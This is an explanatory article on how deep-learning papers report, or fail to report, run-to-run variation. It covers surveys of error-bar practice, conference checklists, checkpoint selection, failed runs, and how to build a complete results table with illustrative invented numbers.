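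The larger disagreements concern ReLU. It was 0.82 points worse than Mish in SqueezeNet but 3.9 points better in Arun Prakash A's small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Ramachandran and colleagues found medians of 77.8% for ReLU and 78.0% for Swish with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. *SG-Blend* (2025) trained the same architecture on the same data with one seed and got 80.36% for ReLU and 75.07% for Swish. This 5-point gap is much larger than the run-to-run variation Pham and colleagues measured for this network, so the training recipe or a failed run is a more likely cause than ordinary seed noise.

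Tuning can also reverse a ranking within one laboratory. In one of 16 settings, an MLP-Mixer network on CIFAR-100, HardSwish, an approximation of Swish that takes less computation, scored 3.4 points below Arun Prakash A's learned function when both used shared hyperparameters. When the learning rate and weight decay were tuned for each function with the same search budget, HardSwish scored higher. Across all 16 settings, tuning reduced the number in which the learned function ranked first from 15 to 11.

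## How often computer-vision papers repeat their runs, and why many do not

If a paper trains each network once and reports one score for each, readers cannot calculate a run-to-run interval. It is unclear how many computer-vision papers do this. There appears to be no large or recent count of repeated runs at CVPR, ICCV or ECCV, the field's three main conferences, although CVPR alone received 16,092 submissions in 2026. The available evidence is one tiny survey of CVPR papers, a broader count that includes some computer vision, and several reviews of neighbouring fields.

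### What researchers have counted

In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten (2023) examined ten papers from CVPR 2016 to 2020: the five most cited and five drawn at random from the 200 most cited. By Trosten's reading, none of them reported any uncertainty or tested a difference for significance, although seven had public code.

Ten papers are far too few to estimate a percentage. Even if they had been drawn at random from the whole conference, finding none that report uncertainty would be compatible with up to 31% of CVPR papers reporting it. Trosten was also the only reader, and he missed at least one case. The most cited paper on the list, which introduced ResNets, gives a mean and standard deviation over five runs for its 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, although its better-known ImageNet results have no error bars.

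In 2020, Pham and colleagues studied a larger sample of 454 papers from the latest editions of eleven conferences in software engineering, AI and computer systems. Of these, 225 trained and evaluated networks, and 19.5 ± 3% of those 225 used repeated identical runs to measure variation. That is about 44 papers, and an ordinary 95% binomial interval would be ±5 points rather than ±3. The eleven conferences included CVPR and ICCV, but the figure combines all of them, so the rate in computer vision could be higher or lower.

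*Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, by Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux, gives a more favourable picture, based on what researchers at these two general machine-learning conferences said about their own work. Respondents typically reported four results per model on each task, and about half used a different seed for each experiment. Only 35.6% of the NeurIPS authors and 48.6% of the ICLR authors replied, and those who take care over their experiments may have been more willing to answer. The two studies also measured different things, since four results for a model need not come from four runs that differ only in their seed.

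The habit of reporting one number extended beyond computer vision. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) looked at papers on reading comprehension, where a program answers questions about a text. Four papers at ICLR 2017 reported results on SQuAD, a popular dataset for this task, and none gave a confidence interval, a statistical test or an average over several runs.

Reporting standard deviations has become much more common in at least one field, machine learning on graph-structured data such as molecules. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract results from 885 peer-reviewed papers, and counted a paper as reporting standard deviations if more than 30% of its results had one. The share of such papers rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there. In a check on ten papers, the extracted results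 were almost always correct, but about a third of the papers' results were missed. These omissions could shift the percentages somewhat but are unlikely to explain a doubling. Several of the field's older datasets are small, so repeated runs probably take less compute there than on ImageNet.

### Medical images

The best recent counts come from medical imaging, where much of the work uses the same kinds of network as the rest of computer vision. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in an image) from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical-imaging conference. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) reviewed a smaller set of papers on AI for surgery.

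| | MICCAI segmentation papers (221) | Surgical AI papers (46) |
|---|---|---|
| No measure of variability | 54.8% | 39.1% |
| Standard deviation | 21% | 23.9% |
| Confidence interval | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Of those with a standard deviation, did not say how they calculated it | 61.7% | 81.0% |

In each review, the percentage for confidence intervals represents one paper. Another 21.7% of the surgical papers used "±" without defining it.

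A standard deviation in these papers may describe how scores vary between patients or images rather than between training runs. In the surgical review, 21 papers gave a standard deviation or an unexplained "±", and only one said it came from different runs. These counts are therefore an upper limit on how many papers measured run-to-run variation, and the true number is probably much lower.

Many papers without error bars still claimed to have the better method. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the 221 segmentation papers together with 126 classification papers from the same conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 10% of the segmentation papers and 13% of the classification papers used a significance test.

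Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated, for each paper, the probability that the top-ranked method was no better than the runner-up. They used the published gap, the number of test images and an assumption about how often two models are right on the same images. They based that assumption on other datasets because papers seldom include the figure. The probability was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and above 30% for 58%. The claims in those 86% may still be true, but the published results are too weak to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

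The median gap in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical winner was ahead by five images. A test set would need at least eight times as many images to support a gap of that size. This calculation treats the trained networks as fixed, so the evidence is even weaker if retraining changes their true accuracy.

### What the conferences ask for

NeurIPS has the most detailed rules. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes the reproducibility checklist that the conference added to its submission process in 2019. The organisers introduced a broader checklist in 2021, and in its only line on statistics they asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. They widened the question in 2023 to include other information about statistical significance, and added several sentences of guidance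 in 2024.

Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) reprint the current guidance on error bars, with their answers, in *To Align or Not To Align*. Under this guidance, authors should state which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the data split. They should also explain the calculation and its assumptions, and say whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error. One-sigma bars are acceptable if labelled. If nobody has checked that the errors are normally distributed, authors should preferably report a two-sigma bar rather than claim a "96% CI".

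This would clear up most of the ambiguity in the surgical papers, but the guidance sets no minimum number of runs and does not mention Student's t. An author with three runs can follow it exactly by reporting the mean ± 2 standard errors, a range that contains the true mean only about 82% of the time.

Authors may also answer "no". The instructions, as copied in *paper information checklist*, call this "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, and one of their examples is that error bars would take too much computation.

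The computer-vision conferences ask for less. In its suggested practices for 2025, CVPR advised authors to reflect on the scope of their claims if, for example, they "did a few runs". ECCV used the same words in 2026. The NeurIPS checklist includes very similar advice under limitations, separately from its item on error bars. CVPR and ECCV also recommend a separate reproducibility checklist as a guide for authors and reviewers. Both conferences encourage these practices but do not require them for acceptance.

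The author guidelines for CVPR 2026 do not mention error bars, seeds or repeated runs. They do introduce a form about computing resources, in which every author must describe the hardware used. Authors can also choose to report the total computation behind a paper, including failed attempts, which would give some idea of how much trial and error preceded the published score. Reviewers do not see any of the form.

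The instructions to reviewers do not require repeated runs either. CVPR's 2026 reviewer guidelines discuss reproducibility in terms of code, which reviewers may check but do not have to. CVPR's training material for reviewers warns against "policy entrepreneurism", which means inventing requirements that the conference does not have, such as demanding that a method win on every benchmark or that authors release their code. A reviewer could easily conclude that insisting on error bars would be the same mistake.

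Timing makes this worse, because CVPR reviewers should not ask for significant new experiments once the reviews are out. A reviewer who notices that every result comes from one run can lower the score but can hardly ask for five more runs. Authors therefore have to run the repeats before submission, although the rules don't require them to.

Some of the advice does reduce the pressure to publish lucky scores. Reviewers should not reject a paper merely because it fails to beat the best published accuracy, and the training material lists "Beats SOTA ⇒ accept" (SOTA means state of the art) as an example of lazy reasoning. It also criticises reviewers who dismiss a result because the difference is small. That criticism is fair when a paper offers some other insight, but readers still have to distinguish a small difference from noise before they can interpret it.

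### Runs that never reach the table

Public checklist answers show that some authors repeat their runs but don't report the variation. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) answers "no" to the question about error bars, explaining that each experiment ran ten times to account for randomness and that the paper reports the mean. The computationally heavy work was already done, and a standard deviation would have taken one more line of code.

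*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) also answers "no". It used three seeds and reports each method's average and best result, which lets readers bound the standard deviation. If the best of the three runs is d points above their average, the standard deviation is between 0.87d and 1.73d. Readers can't do this for the ten-run paper, which reports only the average.

*FACE* (2025), by contrast, answers "yes" and needs only five runs with different seeds to report means and standard deviations, with labelled error bars.

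A "yes" does not always refer to repeated training, though. Gröger and colleagues answer "yes" because they report significance levels for correlations across many pairs of models and tests for differences between groups of pairs. These suit their question, which is whether a score can predict which pretrained models work well together. Counting "yes" answers would therefore not show how many papers measured run-to-run variation, and the answers here are too few to show how common each practice is.

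### The case for a single run

Some researchers do not know that identical training runs can give different scores. In the survey by Pham and colleagues, 31.9% of the 901 respondents were unaware of this, and another 21.8% were unsure. Experience with deep learning made no difference. Others know about the variation but still have arguments for training only once.

**Cost.** Trosten accepts that most researchers lack the time and computing power for repeated runs, and calls this a legitimate point. It is the strongest argument for a single run. With σ = 0.20 points, detecting a gap of 0.2 points takes 17 runs per arm, and few groups could afford that for a large network. A strict requirement would also favour laboratories with more hardware, which may already have an advantage. According to a personal newsletter, *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, acceptance at the conference correlated strongly with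 the number of GPUs. The newsletter's explanation is that more experiments give a better chance of finding something that works. (They also give a better chance of finding something that only appears to work.)

Researchers who cannot do seventeen runs can usually still do a few. Repeating the baseline a few times gives a rough value for σ that can be applied to similar variants. Many groups already train a network dozens of times to choose its settings, and respondents to Bouthillier and Varoquaux's survey typically used up to 50 training runs for this. Using five of those runs for the final comparison instead would often be worthwhile. Where even that is impossible, there is good reason to make a weaker claim, because a single run is no more informative when repeating it is impractical.

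Repeats add little when one network is far ahead. If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 0.20 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.28, so a 2-point gap is about seven standard deviations from zero. This reasoning requires a value of σ measured on a similar network, dataset and training recipe. A single run can also fail outright, as may have happened to Swish in CSP-ResNeXt-50, and the result looks the same as a very large gap. The argument is sound for big improvements on familiar benchmarks, but most published gaps are smaller than that.

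Trosten argues that comparisons between methods are not fair even if every paper reports one run, because researchers differ in how freely they choose among runs, datasets and baselines. This can put careful laboratories at a disadvantage.

Selection can unintentionally inflate published scores. Picard points out that authors change their settings and networks many times before submitting, and may be searching for a lucky seed without knowing it. Peer review adds what Picard calls "evolutionary pressure", because higher scores are more likely to be published. Picard is inclined to believe that many results are overstated for this reason, but inferred this from how much scores vary with the seed and did not test it on published papers.

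Suppose a new activation function is exactly as good as the old one, σ is 0.15 points, and each function gets one run. The new function will appear at least 0.2 points better 17% of the time. If only those results are published, the average reported gain will be about 0.31 points, although the true gain is zero.

**Later replication.** One argument for not repeating runs is that a mistaken claim does little harm, because other researchers will try the method and drop it if it doesn't work. This does happen to widely used methods. For example, none of the three later comparisons described in the previous section reproduced Mish's original lead over both GELU and Swish. But those comparisons appeared six or seven years after Mish, and most methods never receive that much attention.

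Papers can also be slow to replace a method's old results with better published ones. Ritzert found that 67.1% of the graph-learning papers contained at least one result for which another paper had already published a significantly better value under the same method name. In 38.5% of the cases where a better value existed, using it would have closed at least half of the method's gap to the best known result. Some of these mismatches may come from different versions of a method with the same name. Even so, graph-learning papers still often compare new methods with weak baselines. Most now report standard deviations, but that alone does not correct outdated baselines.

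Jordan found that fully trained CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds are almost equally accurate on new images. The network from any single run therefore represents its arm well, but its published score, which readers compare, still depends partly on chance.

Trosten goes further than most critics and argues that parts of deep-learning research meet published criteria for pseudoscience, one of which is unwillingness to test testable claims. One objection is that such a field could not have produced so many working systems. Trosten answers that a single score still carries some information, and that faster computers and larger datasets account for much of the progress. Both points are reasonable, but the first undermines the accusation. Single-run comparisons are weak evidence, but they were often enough when improvements were large. They are much less useful for choosing between two activation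 functions that differ by 0.1 points.

### Ben Recht's objection to the checklist

In July 2025, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht criticised the NeurIPS checklist after seeing reviewers complain about papers without proper error bars. He did not object to the checklist's original question from 2021, which he called "not the worst question in the world". Because so much of machine learning uses randomness, it makes sense to check whether a result is stable, as Recht expects when training a classifier, or varies wildly, as in some reinforcement learning.

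Recht objected to later additions to the NeurIPS checklist, which had grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length, and now included questions about normal approximations and types of error bar. Recht asked why anyone should care whether a person who runs their code ten times has accounted properly for the approximation. "Who does this help?" Recht considers statistics largely a set of arbitrary rules that institutions use to approve things. Recht sees why drug regulators need such rules, but says that nobody has explained whether they improve the roughly 30,000 papers submitted to NeurIPS.

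Recht also argued that statistical care contributed nothing to the last 15 years of progress, and that larger convolutional networks, the Adam optimiser and attention all came from researchers following what felt right. As a recent example, Recht asked whether anyone thinks the move from ReLU to SwiGLU had a deep statistical basis. For a benchmark with only 15 questions, Recht would rather read the answers than calculate an error bar.

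Recht is right that there is little evidence for the detailed rules. NeurIPS introduced its checklist as an experiment but had no control group. Ritzert's figures for graph learning give his view some further support, because the share of papers with standard deviations had levelled off by 2022, before NeurIPS expanded the checklist in 2023 and 2024. However, those expansions were mainly about explaining error bars, and Ritzert counted only whether papers had them.

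The objection is less convincing when the gap between two networks is small. As Recht suggests, the choice of approximation hardly matters with ten runs, but three runs are more common, and then the wrong choice can make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Reading the individual answers makes sense for 15 questions, but it won't show which of two classifiers is better on 10,000 images.

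SwiGLU is also a poor example for Recht's case. The idea may well have come from intuition, but Shazeer tested it with the repeated short runs described earlier, which gave other people a reason to believe the result. In those runs, SwiGLU's lead over ReLU was about five times SwiGLU's run-to-run standard deviation and ten times ReLU's.

Recht's sharpest complaint is that NeurIPS asks authors to disclose their normal approximations but does not make them release their code. Recht attributes this to the conference's dependence on private companies. The checklist does require authors to give others some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results, but for a company's model this can mean limited access. Later that month, *metascience of pull requests* (Recht, 2025) argued for few mandates and advocated only one, stronger norms of openness in code, data and models.

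Open code would let anyone measure the variation that a paper left out, but each reader would have to repeat the training. Rerunning the code with its published seed may also just reproduce a lucky score, as it would have with seed 0 in the ResNet-50 experiments by Wightman and colleagues. Authors who have already trained a network ten times can spare readers the retraining by printing all ten scores.

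## What a complete report of repeated runs contains

Besides every score, a complete report needs only a few more lines, most of them facts the authors already have. The ten invented runs from earlier sections can serve as an example. Suppose they come from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, five with ReLU and five with GELU. Many papers would print only this:

| Activation | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 94.25 |
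| GELU | **94.44** |

### From one bold number to a full table

Readers of this table can't tell whether 94.44% is a single run, the mean of several or the best of them. A table of the best runs would look the same, with 94.47% and 94.62% as its entries. The first additions should therefore be the number of runs and the statistic reported, here the mean of five runs.

A report should list what differed between runs. "Five seeds" is too vague, because in some programs the seed doesn't affect the data order, and in others it also changes the data split.

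Each mean needs its standard deviation, which other researchers can use to decide how many runs to do. The individual scores are even more useful and take one line per arm. Readers can use them to recalculate the interval, spot a failed run or apply a different test.

The main result is the gap, with its 95% interval and the method behind it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends giving the size of the effect first, then the interval and the conditions under which it holds, and the test result last. It also asks authors to describe how they tuned their method and to tune the baselines the same way. With all of this added, the table becomes:

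| | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean test accuracy (%) | **94.25** | **94.44** |
| Standard deviation, s (points) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Score of every run (%) | 94.02, 94.20, 94.25, 94.31, 94.47 | 94.21, 94.38, 94.47, 94.52, 94.62 |
| Runs started / failed | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Tuning runs | 12 | 12 |
| GELU's lead (points) | | 0.19 (−0.04 to 0.42) |

The caption could read:

> We trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the official test set of 10,000 images. We fixed the number of runs (five per arm) in advance. Starting weights, data order and augmentation varied between runs, while the data split, hyperparameters, software and GPU type stayed the same. The interval is Welch's 95% t interval and reflects only variation between runs. For each arm, we tried 12 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, chose one using 5,000 validation images held out from training, and retrained with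 new seeds. We tested each run once, at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. We counted runs below 90% accuracy as failed. Bold marks arms that we could not distinguish from the best.

This is long for a caption, and some of it could go in an appendix. Three of its statements describe when to stop adding runs, which epoch to test and what to do with failed runs. These choices can bias every number in the table.

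### When to stop adding runs

GELU's lead has a p-value of about 0.10, so a researcher might be tempted to train five more networks with each activation function and test again. If the two functions were equally good, this plan would produce a false difference about 8% of the time, not 5%. Further rounds of testing raise the error rate more. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which researchers tested after 10 observations and up to four more times, adding 10 observations each time, and the error rate reached 14.3%.

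*Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, an essay addressed to experimental biologists, makes a reasonable case that the increase in the error rate is modest and bounded if researchers add data only when the first result narrowly misses significance. In the invented experiment, adding five runs per arm only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10 would raise the error rate to about 6%. A more precise estimate is worth that small increase, but readers can judge the tradeoff only if the authors report the extra runs and the rule for adding them.

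Researchers who want to stop early can also plan for it. *AdaStop* (2023) introduces a test for reinforcement-learning agents that determines after each batch of runs whether more are needed, while controlling the overall error rate. It handles only one task at a time, and some of its guarantees for comparing means are still incomplete. Holmes and Walker (2026) adapt ordinary tests in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*. After each observation, their method calculates the probability that the test would find a difference at its planned sample size if the remaining data came from equally good arms. The researcher can stop when that probability is high enough. For five runs per arm, fixing the number in advance is simpler.

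### Which epoch to test

Training programs often save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after every epoch. If researchers test every checkpoint and report only the highest score, that score reflects luck as well as the network's quality.

Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much of the accuracy gained by checkpoint selection is real. They trained networks to recognise emotions from brain recordings, chose the best checkpoint on one set of recordings and scored it on another. In the first experiment, choosing among 80 checkpoints instead of five raised a graph network's accuracy by 6.24 points on the recordings used for the choice. On the other recordings, accuracy changed by −1.24 points (interval −2.67 to 0.26), so there was no sign of a real gain.

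A second experiment, which trained and tested on separate recording sessions, gave a different result. Across three datasets, choosing the best-scoring checkpoint raised the same network's score by 8 to 9 points on the recordings used to choose it, but by only 2.75 to 4.47 points on the others. Some checkpoints really were better, but the selected score exaggerated the improvement by a factor of about two to three. The inflation is probably much smaller on CIFAR-10, where scores vary less, but the differences being compared are smaller too.

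This practice also occurs in image classification. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026) saved 24 checkpoints based on validation results, scored them all on the test set and reported the one with the highest F1 score. According to the paper, checkpoints with high validation scores sometimes did much worse on the test set, by up to 4 points of accuracy. That drop is a reason to report the uncertainty or use more validation images, because selecting a checkpoint on the test set hides the drop. The paper's "soups", which average the weights of several checkpoints, were chosen on validation data alone, so comparing them with a single checkpoint chosen on the test set would put the soups at a disadvantage.

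Validation data can also mislead if the selection measure is poor. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of systems that detect computer intrusions, compared ten graph networks with ten linear models. The graph networks did much better when the auditors chose checkpoints by the lowest loss on harmless validation data. The averages were much closer when the auditors used the final checkpoint or chose checkpoints by test results. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was sometimes the first one.

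For a paper about accuracy, validation accuracy is the natural measure for choosing which epoch to report. *Don't stop me now* (2026) found that choosing by the target metric on validation data was generally effective on the UCI datasets, a standard public collection. Always using the last epoch is also defensible, since it involves no selection. Researchers should apply the same rule to both arms and test each run once.

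### Runs that fail

Suppose the GELU run that scored 94.21% had instead collapsed to 10%, the score expected from guessing. The mean of all five runs would be 77.60%, and the mean of the other four would be 94.50%. Dropping the failed run without comment would therefore make GELU look better than it did when all five runs worked.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises researchers to write down their criteria for excluding runs before they start, and never to exclude a run because its score is bad. A power cut is a valid reason to repeat a run, but a collapse during training should be counted because it is a result of the training recipe. If exclusions change the main result much, a paper should report it with and without the excluded runs, along with the number of failures. Here, that means reporting 77.60% with the collapsed run, 94.50% without it, and "1 of 5 runs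 failed".

In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (October 2026), Choi, Kang and Ahn proposed reporting failures in a standard "recipe card", which would accompany the model card, the description usually published with a model. They found that none of 300 model cards for fine-tuned language models gave a failure rate, and only three reported more than one training run.

The author of a recipe card first sets a minimum score, the highest acceptable failure rate and the number of runs. The card then gives the number of runs that fell below the minimum, including any that the publisher discarded, and an upper bound on the failure rate. If none of N runs failed, the bound at 90% confidence is

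U = 1 − 0.1^(1/N).

This is the failure rate at which N clean runs in a row would still happen 10% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 22 | 10% |
| 59 | 4% |

The "5 / 0" in the invented table therefore shows very little about how often training fails. With one failure in five runs, the bound would be 58%.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned language models 2,124 times, with 59 runs for each of 36 recipes. One recipe had a mean score of 0.884, above the minimum acceptable score of 0.70, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below that minimum. Most of the others scored about 0.97, so almost no runs scored near the mean. Of the 27 recipes with a mean above 0.70, 15 scored below 0.70 in more than a tenth of their runs.

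A failure count applies only to the exact recipe and task it was measured on. One recipe had no failures in 59 runs on its original task, but 20 of 29 runs failed when Choi and colleagues used the same procedure on a related task. A new activation function also needs its own count.

The main objection is the computing time required. Twenty-two runs took under an hour for the largest language model in the study, but most groups couldn't train on ImageNet from scratch that many times. Even with 22 runs, a recipe that fails only 5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing the 10% limit. Outsiders also can't check that the publisher counted every run. The full card makes most sense for recipes that other people will rerun and deploy. For a comparison of two activation functions, it is enough to state how many runs were started and how many failed, as long as readers don't take 0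 failures in 5 runs as proof of reliability.

### Figures, rounding and bold type

Readers can't interpret a shaded band or error bar unless the caption defines it. The bands in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* show 1.96 standard errors, and bands of one standard deviation over the same 20 runs would be 2.3 times as wide. Readers also need to know the source of the variation. *Local-Order Auxiliary Losses Can Improve Autoencoder Reconstruction* (2025) labels the standard deviations in a table as being over training runs and those in a figure as being over parts of the validation data.

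When two models are trained five times each, the clearest figure shows all ten scores as dots and the confidence interval for the difference in means in a separate panel. The NeurIPS guidance, reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

Rounding should match the width of the interval. With 10,000 test images, each image changes accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, so the third decimal place of a single run's accuracy is always zero. For a mean with an interval of ±0.19, either 94.44 ± 0.19 or 94.4 ± 0.2 is reasonable, but 94.440 is not. The gap between means should keep its second decimal place, because at one decimal place an interval of −0.04 to 0.42 becomes 0.0 to 0.4, and readers can no longer see that it includes negative values. Authors should calculate the gap from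 the unrounded means.

Bold type should mark every arm tied for best, as Bouthillier and colleagues recommend. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, does this well. It bolds every method that is not significantly worse than the best, names the test and the correction in the caption, and marks the highest average in green.

Two bold entries may still differ from each other. In *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of programs that generate time series, 11.7% of the pairs compared were clearly different even though a third method tied with both.

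### Wording for four kinds of result

The sentence that most readers remember is the claim in the abstract, so it should match the table. These examples use the same two activation functions with different invented results:

| Result | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Clear gap | "GELU was 0.19 points more accurate than ReLU (95% interval 0.09 to 0.29, 20 runs each)." |
| Unclear gap | "GELU's mean was 0.19 points higher, but five runs each could not show which is better (95% interval −0.04 to 0.42)." |
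| Demonstrated equality | "GELU and ReLU were equally accurate to within 0.2 points, a margin we set in advance (90% interval for the gap −0.07 to 0.11, 20 runs each)." |
| Single run only | "GELU scored 94.62% and ReLU 94.31% in one run each. We did not measure run-to-run variation." |

Even the first sentence is only about this network, dataset and training recipe. "GELU is better than ReLU" would need evidence from many more.

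*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* shows how to state such limits. The paper tested whether artificial images help a detector recognise rubbish held up to a campus bin, using the same four seeds for each of its seven main training sets. Adding pictures of isolated objects changed mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, by −0.012, with an interval of −0.064 to 0.053. The paper concludes that this establishes neither a benefit nor a loss. It calls its single-seed experiments exploratory, and it draws no strong conclusions about individual classes because only two of the 31 test photographs show glass.

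The paper also reports a result that the researchers discarded. Pasting hands into the artificial images at first seemed to help, with a gain of 0.088 and an interval of 0.007 to 0.183. The researchers then found that two of the six hands came from test photographs, so they rebuilt the images using only hands from training photographs and repeated all four runs. The gain fell to 0.034, with an interval of −0.063 to 0.199, which the paper says "does not support a reliable hand-composite effect".

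The bootstrap intervals are too narrow, as is usual with only four runs. For images with replaced backgrounds, the bootstrap interval is 0.50 to 0.62, but a t interval computed from the reported standard deviation of 0.076 is about 0.44 to 0.68. The paper avoids overclaiming by stating that an interval that excludes zero shows only that the four runs agree.
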